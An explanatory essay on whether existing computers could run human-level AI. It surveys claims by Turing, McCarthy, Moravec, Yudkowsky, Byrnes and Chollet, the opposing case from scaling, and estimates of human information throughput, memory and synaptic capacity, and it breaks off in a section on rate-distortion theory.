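# Does human-level AI need more hardware than we already have? The argument from the limits of the human mind

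## What exactly is the claim, and who has made it?

Human-level AI is a computer system that can do the intellectual work of a capable person, including unfamiliar work that it first has to learn. Researchers disagree about how much hardware this needs. The largest AI companies build ever bigger data centres because they expect bigger systems to be more capable. A smaller group, including two founders of the field, has held that existing machines are large enough, or nearly so, and that the missing part is the program. They point out that people think slowly, lose most of what they see and hear within moments, and remember little of what happens to them, yet people invented calculus. They conclude that a computer of modest size might do as well if somebody knew how to program it.

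### Bits, operations and parameters

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, so a letter from an alphabet of 32 equally likely letters carries 5 bits. A letter the reader could have guessed carries fewer. Eight bits make a byte, and a million bytes make a megabyte.

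A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed as the number of these operations it performs each second. A machine can have plenty of speed but too little memory, or the reverse, so a claim that some computer is "enough" is a claim about both its speed and its memory.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The multipliers are adjustable numbers called parameters, which a training program sets automatically. The program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Training compute is the total number of operations this process takes. Running compute is the number of operations per second the trained system needs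 to work. A system can need a lot of training compute but little running compute.

A hobbyist's chatbot, described in Hackaday's *Not-So-Large Language Model Fits On A Floppy Disk* (2026), has all of these parts in miniature. Its network has 367,000 parameters of 8 bits each and runs in 540 kilobytes of memory on a PC with a 486 processor, a chip from 1989. To produce one fragment of text, a network of this type does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 730,000 operations in total, which a 486 can manage. The chatbot holds 3,500 facts, or one for every 840 bits of parameters, and makes things up outside those facts. Opus 5.5, one of the strongest AI models of 2026, trained the network, and the old PC only runs it.

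The brain's nearest counterpart to a parameter is the synapse, a junction through which one nerve cell influences another. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. It has no separate training phase, since people learn and work at the same time with the same tissue.

### Four steps and a separate question

The argument for modest hardware goes like this:

1. People store little information and process it slowly.
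2. Their methods are lossy: they discard information that nobody can recover afterwards. Someone who read a novel last year still has the plot and has lost nearly all of the sentences.
3. The brain does human-level work within those limits, so its storage and its operations are an upper bound on what an equally able program needs.
4. Existing computers exceed that bound, so they would suffice if someone found the program.

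Human-level thought happens in the brain, so it cannot require more than the brain contains. This upper bound does not depend on people being forgetful or slow, and the same reasoning would apply if the brain were a thousand times larger. Forgetfulness and slowness matter because they are supposed to make the bound low.

The total is small if one counts only what a person can recall and report, but many orders of magnitude larger if one counts every signal that crosses every synapse. A short answer can also take an enormous amount of computation. The two prime factors of certain 600-digit numbers would fit on a single page, but nobody has the computing power to find them with known methods. So the narrowness of conscious thought does not show that the machinery under it needs little computation. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in an essay on the website Edge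 that a few bits of a problem cross the conscious surface while "billions of noisy neural signals seethe below".

The four steps leave open how long it would take to find the program. Someone could accept the whole argument and expect the discovery next year or in three centuries. If existing computers could already run a far more capable system than anyone knows how to program, the world is in a state of hardware overhang, and the discovery could have large effects as soon as somebody makes it. A participant in the online discussion *LLMs won't lead to AGI* wondered whether there is already more than enough computing power and data for a superhuman system, with only one clever idea missing that might turn up tomorrow. That is possible, but the argument doesn't make tomorrow more likely than any other day.

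### Turing, McCarthy and Moravec

The British mathematician Alan Turing estimated the hardware and the programming time in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a machine with 10⁹ bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

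Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits was a guess, though he gave some reasons for it. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favored the low end and supposed that most of the capacity went to visual impressions, with only a small fraction used for the higher kinds of thinking. He added that 10⁹ bits should be enough, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, half of what he estimated for the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough, because their components worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

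Turing based his estimate of the programming time on his own output of about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the store. This assumes that they take no days off and, as Turing noted, that they discard nothing. He wanted a faster method than 3,000 person-years of programming, so he proposed writing a program for the mind of a child and then teaching it. That weakens the link between his estimates of storage and programming time, because if the machine acquires most of its 10⁹ bits by learning, people could have far less to write.

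Five minutes of typed conversation is a much lower bar than the work of a capable person. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, set no test, but he was more definite about the machines. In 1955 he and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which is usually treated as the start of the field. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of them. McCarthy went further in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers he last revised in 2007. He wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He offered no calculation. He also thought that reaching human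 level would take fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would happen.

Moravec was much less sure. In an essay on Edge, he explained why the hardware and the search for a program have to be considered together. An engineer can imitate the brain in fine detail, by copying each nerve cell, or more coarsely, by replacing a whole small circuit, such as one that detects edges in an image, with a few lines of code that give the same result. A coarser imitation needs fewer operations, but there are more possible programs to consider, so an efficient one is harder to find. Moravec wrote that highly abstract programs might implement humanlike intelligence on existing computers, "as AI traditionalists imagine", but that they might take lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses.

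Moravec then allowed for a worse case, in which even the most efficient program needs many times the power and memory of a PC and is superhumanly difficult to devise. He also considered a shortcut using an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs into faster equivalents. A sufficiently powerful one could turn a cell-by-cell simulation of the brain into efficient code, but he saw that it would need superhuman mental power of its own, because it would be solving the whole AI problem by itself. He is therefore a proponent only in a weak sense, because he thought that the claim might be true and that nobody could tell.

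### From a 286 chip to a gaming card

The boldest version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, in an exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, quotes it in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent intelligence at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. He expected less of human programmers, but would not be surprised if the best they could manage, after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work, was AGI on a home computer from 1995.

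Byrnes found no written justification for these statements, and he reports two objections to the 286. One concerns memory. The chip can address at most 16 megabytes (about 1.3 × 10⁸ bits, or 13 percent of Turing's figure), and clever programming can't fit more into that space. Byrnes has a hunch that the world is too complicated for a mind with so little stored knowledge, and he suspects the chip is too slow to work things out each time instead of remembering them.

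The other objection, from a commenter he cites, is that a 286 is too slow to watch live video, because a program would have to perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. That is true of good video, since a million pixels at 30 frames a second makes 30 million pixels a second, and a 286 ran at roughly 10 million clock ticks a second. But the objection fails for video of 320 by 200 pixels at ten frames a second, which leaves about fifteen ticks for each pixel. And blind people do intellectual work of every kind, as Turing already recognised in his proviso. The memory objection is harder to answer, but it rests on a hunch about how much a person has to know.

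Byrnes's own claim is about a far bigger machine. He gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough for human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough for at least a fifth of human speed. By "human-level" he means able to invent new science and technology on a par with the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that someone already knows how to build the system and that people, or the system itself, have spent a few years making it more efficient. The odds apply to running the system, and they draw on his estimate that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough. He calls all of his numbers rough, and his first answer to his own question is "I don't know".

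The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, about 1,500 times what a 286 can address, and is tens of millions of times faster. Even so, many people would consider Byrnes extremely optimistic about hardware. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 forecasters was that an AI at parity with people would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated, which would take several thousand such cards. Byrnes considers this too high by a factor of at least 3,000, although the Metaculus question required much less than matching von Neumann's abilities. He speculates that the forecasters expected no important improvement in methods and extrapolated from the systems they knew.

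The earliest human-level systems might need more hardware than later ones, but Byrnes doubts they will be so wasteful that they barely run on the world's largest computers. People tinker far more on small clusters than on giant ones, and a start-up or university group that found a much better method might first try to reach human level with the machines it had.

Byrnes has since extended the claim to training. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into training language models in 2022. He expects this from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover, and he offers the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as proof that one exists. The cortex consists of some 100 million similar units, its design has to fit into a rather small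 genome, and the same design that people had on the savannah later let them farm and build rockets. This is a fair argument that the learning method has a short description, but a weaker one that training needs little compute. In his earlier post, Byrnes had no great explanation for why the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models.

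The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in 2018, which Byrnes also quotes. Christiano said that chess feels as if it takes all of a person's intelligence, yet a program much smaller than an insect's brain plays it far better than people do. Byrnes's rough check supports this. He thinks fewer than 50 million parameters are enough for superhuman chess, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano added that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed purely for science and engineering, would outcompete people by a wide margin.

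### A program of 10,000 lines

Other recent versions of the claim estimate the size of the software. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has guessed at a billion parameters for the part of a system that thinks. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests for AI, discussed size in lines of code in Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, a March 2026 podcast episode with a chapter on whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he believes true AGI might be a codebase shorter than that, operating on a large base of knowledge.

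Chollet's standard is how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill, given what it already knew and how different the new task is from earlier ones. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, defines AGI as a system that matches humans in this learning efficiency. Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, looks for the shortest symbolic program that accounts for the data, on the principle that the shortest description is the most likely to hold for new cases. He hopes this will need much less data than fitting billions of parameters. According to Summify, he estimates the chance of success at 10 to 15 percent.

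At 40 characters a line, 10,000 lines come to about 3 million bits, roughly the size of the network in the floppy-disk chatbot. The chatbot's computer might still be unable to run them, because the knowledge base could be any size, and even a ten-line program can take a supercomputer a century to run if it works by trying every possibility. A short program would mean that people have less to invent, but we still wouldn't know how much memory or speed it needs.

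The proponents therefore disagree with one another by large factors, and about different quantities:

| Proponent | Machine | Storage in bits | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Speed of 1950, larger memory | 10⁹ | Five minutes of typed conversation |
| McCarthy, 2007 | Computer of the 1970s | No figure | "Intelligence", with no test |
| Moravec, on Edge | A PC of his day, perhaps | No figure | Humanlike intelligence |
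| Yudkowsky | 286 chip, with a superintelligence as programmer | 1.3 × 10⁸ at most | Human-equivalent thought at human speed |
| Yudkowsky | Home computer of 1995, after centuries of work | About 10⁸, plus a disk | General intelligence |
| Byrnes, 2023 | One RTX 4090 | 2 × 10¹¹ | Science at von Neumann's level |
| Chollet, 2026 | No figure | 3 × 10⁶ for the program, knowledge extra | Learn as efficiently as people |

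Evidence against one row doesn't necessarily count against the others. If someone showed that a mind needs a gigabyte of knowledge, that would rule out the 286 but not Byrnes's gaming card, which has memory to spare.

### The opposing view: capability comes from scale

Most of the industry works on a different assumption, that capability comes mainly from bigger networks, more data and more training compute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years, general methods that exploited growing computing power kept beating methods that relied on researchers' own insight. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. With enough data, each doubling of the parameters cut the error by about 5 percent.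 An engineer who has such a curve can improve a model by making it bigger, without a new idea.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks they are wrong, and points out that in the same scaling measurements, the curve for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, differs from the curve for an older type. Networks of the same size can have different abilities depending on the method, so we cannot use the curve for one method to determine how large a network would need to be under a method nobody has invented yet.

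Chollet concedes part of the case for scale. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he credits the breakthroughs of the 2010s largely to falling computing costs, but complains that ever-larger models then made it harder to tell memorised skill from general intelligence. His newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in small unfamiliar games without instructions, so that memory will not help. On the first version of the test, according to Summify, language models scored below 10 percent even as they grew enormously. Scores then jumped suddenly with reasoning models, which are also large but work through a problem in steps before they answer. Systems with further training against automatic checks came close to the maximum on the second version.

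Such successes on large machines are not evidence that small ones must fail. The first computers to play chess well were far bigger than the phones that now play it better. To refute the claim, someone would have to prove a lower bound, a minimum of memory or operations below which no program can do human-level work. Nobody has proved such a bound or written a program that does human-level work on modest hardware.

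## How much information does a person take in and keep?

The argument for modest hardware starts from the claim that people store little information and process it slowly. Researchers measure speed as throughput, the number of bits per second that pass from a person's senses into their actions. They estimate storage as either content (the information someone has learned) or capacity (the most that the brain tissue could hold). Most estimates of content lie between a hundred megabytes and a hundred gigabytes. Estimates of capacity reach tens of terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes), so it matters which of the two an author means.

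### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gathers measurements of human performance from most of a century of research and concludes that people process information at about 10 bits a second, whether typing, playing video games or memorising cards.

Take an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At five characters a word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. With 32 equally likely keys, that would be 50 bits a second. But English text is so predictable that its real content is only about 1 bit per character. So the typist's throughput is:

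2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on this predictability. When they have to copy random letters, they slow down sharply.

The general method treats behaviour as a choice among possible actions. If action i has probability pᵢ, an observer's uncertainty about what comes next is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. Some of that uncertainty is noise, the part that would remain even if the observer knew the task and everything that had happened before. Throughput is H minus the noise. A typist who makes no mistakes has no noise, because the manuscript determines every keystroke. Holding a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 adds nothing to throughput, because the text is the same. The method therefore needs a task with a standard of success, and Zheng and Meister accept that it would be hard to apply to dancing or dreaming.

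In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argued that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because perception runs at about the same rate when nobody has to move. He cited, among other evidence, blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube and then solves it blindfolded. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits a second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about 5.

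Ten bits a second is a round number. The rates in the survey run from about 5 bits a second, for pressing the key that matches a lamp, to 45 for reading and 50 for recognising drawings. Zheng and Meister consider these differences small compared with the rate at which the senses collect information. A cone, one of the cells in the eye that respond to light in daytime, produces a signal that has a range of about 100 millivolts, carries about 1 millivolt of noise and can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives 20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits a second. One eye has 6 million cones, so together they collect about 1.6 billion bits a second. The typist's rate is roughly one hundred-millionth of that.

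### Objections to the 10-bit figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the survey left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He expected a "vastly higher bit rate" if those were included, but he accepted the figure for conscious tasks and memories.

Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, gives an example in which 14 groups of joints can each take only ten positions, recorded ten times a second. Describing the body's posture then requires 14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second. This overstates the information in those joints, because a knee's position largely predicts where it will be a tenth of a second later. But the example also omits most of the 200 or more ways the body's parts can move. Either way, motor control probably needs more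 than 10 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister's method excludes such signals on purpose. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses the Rubik's Cube to explain what the method counts. A solver who decides to turn one face has made one choice from a short list. Placing the fingers, keeping a grip and correcting the movement by touch add nothing to the count because they all serve that choice. The omission matters to the hardware argument only if the machine needs a body, and a program that invents mathematics doesn't need one. Yudkowsky also excluded fine motor control from his claim that a 286 would be enough.

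A system can also do a lot of internal work to produce a small output, as a computer does when it factors a large number. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each answer carried about 10 bits, but the network needed 650,000 artificial neurons to extract them from an image of 1.2 million bits. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet because that many neurons would occupy only a few square millimetres of cortex, which makes it hard to see why people can't run many such networks at once. Jiang points out that all the existing rates were measured from behaviour, so people might have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured yet.

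Other researchers question whether the rate is constant. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that earlier evidence for a fixed rate came from simple choices, such as which key to press. They had people follow a moving target and separated the predictable part of its movement from the unexpected changes they had to correct for. The information rate for corrections rose with the difficulty of the task. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated only 3 to 4 bits a second for the processes that select what reaches the conscious mind. These results suggest that 10 bits a second is more a typical value for demanding tasks than a constant, though the rate remains far below a billion bits a second.

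People see sharply only within a few degrees of the point they are looking at, but everything seems sharp because they can look anywhere. Many people feel that they take in a whole scene in full detail at a glance, which Zheng and Meister regard as an illusion. Dinner guests who close their eyes and try to describe the table soon find that they took in little of it.

Images may still leave traces in the brain that nobody can report. Zheng and Meister respond by pointing to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The edges they saw lay within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed to match. Even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, they gained only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. This calculation is fair for one simple regularity, but recognising a face or an accent depends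 on much subtler ones, and the experiment doesn't show how many bits those require.

### Estimates of what people remember

A person who took in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 70 years, and forgot nothing, would end up with:

10 × 3,600 × 16 × 365 × 70 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 1.8 gigabytes

In *How much do people remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people retain after forgetting. He used several methods, including one based on rates of learning and forgetting, and all of them gave about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Spread over 70 years of waking life, that is 0.7 bits a second. Turing had guessed that a machine would need the same amount of storage to play his imitation game.

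*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes another of Landauer's methods, which uses memory for pictures. He imagined that the brain labels each picture with a random string of bits. If the strings are short, a new picture's string will often match an old one by chance, and the person will claim to have seen the picture before. From the rate of these errors, Landauer estimated that the strings are 10 to 14 bits long.

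A later experiment on picture memory also produced a low estimate, even though people remembered a large number of pictures. For *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 objects over five and a half hours. Afterwards, people could tell an object they had seen from another of the same kind 88 percent of the time. According to Mollica and Piantadosi, Brady's group estimated that memory could encode 2¹³·⁸ (about 14,000) different items, or 13.8 bits per picture, which is within Landauer's range. For 2,500 pictures that makes 34,500 bits, or 1.7 bits for each second of the session. This is a minimum, because it counts only the detail needed to pass the test, and people may have remembered more.

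Mollica and Piantadosi's own estimate covers knowledge of a language. For each kind of knowledge they work out how uncertain a learner is beforehand and how uncertain afterwards, and they count the difference as information stored. An adult English speaker who knows 40,000 words and idioms has learned about 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it about what words mean:

| Kind of knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) | Share of best guess |
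|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 0.006% |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 | 3.2% |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 96.1% |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 0.6% |
| Grammar (syntax) | 134 | 697 | 1,394 | 0.006% |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 | 100% |

To measure meaning, they treat each word as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions, a number taken from earlier research on word meanings. Learning a word narrows down its position by about 1 bit per dimension, so 40,000 words take 40,000 × 300 × 1 = 12 million bits. No theory of word meaning is generally accepted, so the total depends on that one multiplication. Their low estimate instead assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. Even this takes more than half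 a million bits.

Mollica and Piantadosi measure grammar by how many ways the words of a sentence could group together. Three words can group in two ways, so knowing the right one is worth 1 bit. Eleven words can group in 16,796 ways, so the right one is worth 14 bits. They added up these values for 111 textbook sentences that cover a wide range of English constructions and got 697 bits, which is less information than the meanings of three words contain. This total counts only the choices that a grammar has to settle, so a program that parsed the sentences could be much longer.

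These totals leave out tone of voice, the conventions of conversation and the habits of individual speakers. The high estimate of about 5 megabytes would still fit in the 16 megabytes that a 286 can address, but Landauer's estimate of 125 megabytes for everything a person remembers would not.

### Byrnes's 10 gigabytes, and Kim Peek

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated how much knowledge a human-level system would need, including knowledge for perception and movement. He started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020. He guessed that engineers could compress it to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it would still contain a hundred times more about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities and insects than any person knows. A person's knowledge of such things would therefore take about 1 gigabyte. He assumed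 that this knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex and multiplied by ten, which gave at most about 10 gigabytes in total. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second, a rate he thought rather high, would accumulate the same amount in 25 years.

The factor of a hundred is a guess, and Byrnes says he is open to arguments that it is far off. One commenter objected that he had assumed his conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already stored all the information needed for human-level language ability. Byrnes thinks people surpass language models mainly at working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, and he doesn't attribute this to storing more information. He also asks what else could fill hundreds of gigabytes. Programs already do at least a decent job of recognising speech, analysing images and controlling robots, and he believes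 each would compress to less than a gigabyte.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes, after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, told him to consider people with extraordinary memories. The best known is Kim Peek, an American who had supposedly memorised 9,000 or perhaps 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes worked out that the books might take about 3 gigabytes as compressed English text. But Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, and Byrnes felt "pretty shaky" about his 10-gigabyte claim because he didn't know whether Peek could have memorised books of random letters or was storing pictures of the pages, including any smudges.

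Peek's books could take up less space than that. At 1 bit per character, 9,000 books with half a million characters each would total 4.5 billion bits, or about 0.6 gigabytes. Byrnes also relied on second-hand reports of what Peek could do, and Zheng and Meister doubt stories of photographic memory in general. They discuss an artist who paints whole cities after a single helicopter flight. Suppose he remembered 1,000 buildings after 45 minutes, correctly recalling which of 1,000 possible styles each one had. That would be 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits a second, and he actually gets details wrong. Peek's case is a good reason to be less sure of the 10-gigabyte limit, but weak evidence that anybody stores 100 gigabytes.

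### What the synapses could hold

Estimates of capacity come out far higher because they start from the brain's tissue. Thomas Bartol and colleagues, in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), compared the sizes of synapses in a reconstructed piece of rat brain. They concluded that a synapse can take about 26 distinguishable strengths, which is log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. If each of the 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain can hold that much, the total is:

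10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 59 terabytes

This is about 32,000 times the 1.8 gigabytes a person could take in over a lifetime at 10 bits a second. The brain has nearly 7,000 synapses for each of those bits. Zheng and Meister make the same comparison with a more generous estimate of the brain's content. They allow a century of learning without sleep, or just under 4 gigabytes, and add 0.8 gigabytes for the genome, as if each of its 3 billion letters independently shaped the brain. They still find that the synapses could hold about ten thousand times more.

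The figure of 59 terabytes is an upper limit. The calculation assumes that every synapse can take any strength regardless of the others and that the resulting brain would still work, and Zheng and Meister call the result a vast overestimate. The calculation also applies a measurement from one part of a rat's brain to the whole human brain.

Estimates depend heavily on what an author counts as the unit of storage. John von Neumann, in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), reached 10²⁰ bits by counting all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, although an impulse may leave no memory. Wolff (2016), in *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge*, assumed a little under 1 bit per nerve cell and got only 1 to 10 gigabytes. As a check, he reasoned that a person's knowledge is about the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, because most people know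 little of what is in it but know other things that would fill about as much space. The encyclopedia fits on two compact discs when compressed.

Landauer drew the same distinction between content and capacity in *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities* (1988), his reply to L. Hunter's critique of his estimate.

### Why so many synapses for so little knowledge?

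One possible reason is that the brain keeps many copies of everything, because nerve cells are noisy and some die. Zheng and Meister doubt that it keeps many spare cells, because a single cell of each type covers each point of the visual field in a primate's retina, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of that field. But they think the brain has ample room to store memories wastefully, with much repetition among synapses.

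*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives an example of such repetition. An image-recognition program can learn to detect edges once and apply the same parameters all over the picture. The visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling its own part of the view, and Byrnes thinks each patch has to learn edge detection separately. If so, the 2 bits the kittens learned about stripes occupied an enormous number of synapses. But the visual cortex makes up only 18 percent of the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, and Byrnes has no comparably neat explanation for the rest.

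Meister has suggested that much of the brain's tissue may serve to switch between tasks. A driver who glances from the mirror to the speedometer needs a different 10 bits each time. Meister told The Transmitter that the circuits rerouting information this quickly might account for the billion neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that handles goals and decisions. Experimenters have hardly explored the idea because they usually have subjects repeat the same task.

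Byrnes's broader explanation is that synapses compute as well as store information. Signals have to pass through the synapse itself, so a piece of knowledge used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. A computer could store one copy and have the processor fetch it for each calculation, so its memory could be a thousand times smaller.

Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of the post and argued with Byrnes in the comments, thinks that a more compact store generally takes more operations to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but the computer has to go through all of the network's parameters to draw a single point. An indexed table of the same scene takes up much more space, but the computer can look up the point in a few steps. Cannell thinks that the brain is like the table, and that an efficient machine would also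 need a large store. He estimated that running a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 100 RTX 4090 cards, because a single card can't move data in and out of its memory fast enough.

Byrnes replied that if the brain used extra synapses to save operations, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, but he estimated that it gets about a tenth as much. Cannell estimated that the two were roughly equal, and added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text. Both estimates depend on guesses about how many operations go into a thought, so the exchange didn't settle how far a machine could compress human knowledge without slowing down.

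Cannell's remark about text leads to the last candidate, spare capacity for learning. People are far more data-efficient than language models, meaning that they need far less experience to reach a given skill. In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes wrote that he had been careless about the difference between useful content and capacity, and he suggested why a learner needs so much more capacity than content. The cortex may keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses about the world, each with a tiny degree of belief, in case evidence for one of them gradually builds up. What a person believes and acts on would be a small part of the total. This would also explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

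A system that had finished learning could discard the spare hypotheses and fit into much less memory. But a human-level system has to learn unfamiliar work, so it can't discard all of them. Byrnes agrees that a real AGI must keep learning while it works. He guesses that the spare hypotheses matter for less than 1 percent of the signals that cross synapses, and that a compact store of the main beliefs would be enough for the rest.

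Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes is about four times the memory of the RTX 4090. He still gave the card a 75 percent chance of being enough, because he had already allowed for errors of that size. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge a hundred times every second. If the system needed all 100 gigabytes, it would have to keep most of it in the PC's slower main memory or on its disk. Byrnes suggests this might be tolerable because people don't search their whole memory either. For example, someone might not notice that a painting resembles a silly drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing, and then see the likeness at once.

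## In what sense is human thinking lossy, and does that make it cheap?

The second step in the argument for modest hardware is that human thinking is lossy, meaning it permanently discards information. *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory* (Bates and Jacobs, 2020) compares human memory to an MP3 file, which uses about a tenth as many bits as the original recording, partly by leaving out frequencies that people hear poorly. But storing less can take more computation. Making an MP3 takes far more operations than copying the recording, because the program has to calculate which parts of the sound can be removed without listeners noticing.

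### The fewest bits for a given error

Rate-distortion theory is the mathematics of the fewest bits needed to keep errors below a chosen level. Let x be the true value of something, such as the diameter of an apple, and let x̂ be the value someone later remembers. A distortion function d(x, x̂) puts a number on how bad each error is. A common choice is the squared error, (x − x̂)². The rate is the mutual information between x and x̂, which is the number of bits that the remembered value reveals, on average, about the true one:

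I(x; x̂) = Σ p(x, x̂) log₂ [p(x, x̂) / (p(x) p(x̂))]

The sum runs over all pairs of true and remembered values. The rate-distortion function is:

R(D) = the minimum of I(x; x̂) over all ways of remembering whose average distortion is at most D

R(D) is the minimum number of bits a memory needs to keep its average error at or below D. It depends on how often each value occurs and on which errors matter. A memory for apple sizes, for example, doesn't need many bits for apples as big as melons, which are rare, or for differences that don't matter to the cook.

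There is a simple formula for values that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², when the distortion is the squared error. Weissman (2018), in *Lecture 17*, derives it:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D is less than σ², and 0 otherwise

Suppose that apple diameters have a standard deviation of 8 millimetres, so that σ² = 64. The typical error in this table is the square root of D:

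| Typical error | D | σ²/D | Bits per apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 mm | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 mm | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 mm | 1 | 64 | 3 |
| 0.1 mm | 0.01 | 6,400 | 6.3 |

A person who remembers nothing about an apple can guess the average size and will typically be 8 millimetres off. Each bit of memory about its size halves the error, and remembering the size exactly would take infinitely many bits.

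The formula gives the number of bits needed, but not the amount of computation it takes to use so few. With one bit per apple, the obvious method is to record whether each apple is larger or smaller than average, and later guess the mean size of that half. Weissman gives the distortion as 0.363σ², or a typical error of 4.8 millimetres instead of the formula's 4. To do better, one has to describe many apples together. Cover and Thomas point out in *Elements of Information Theory* (1991) that this helps even if the apples' sizes are unrelated.

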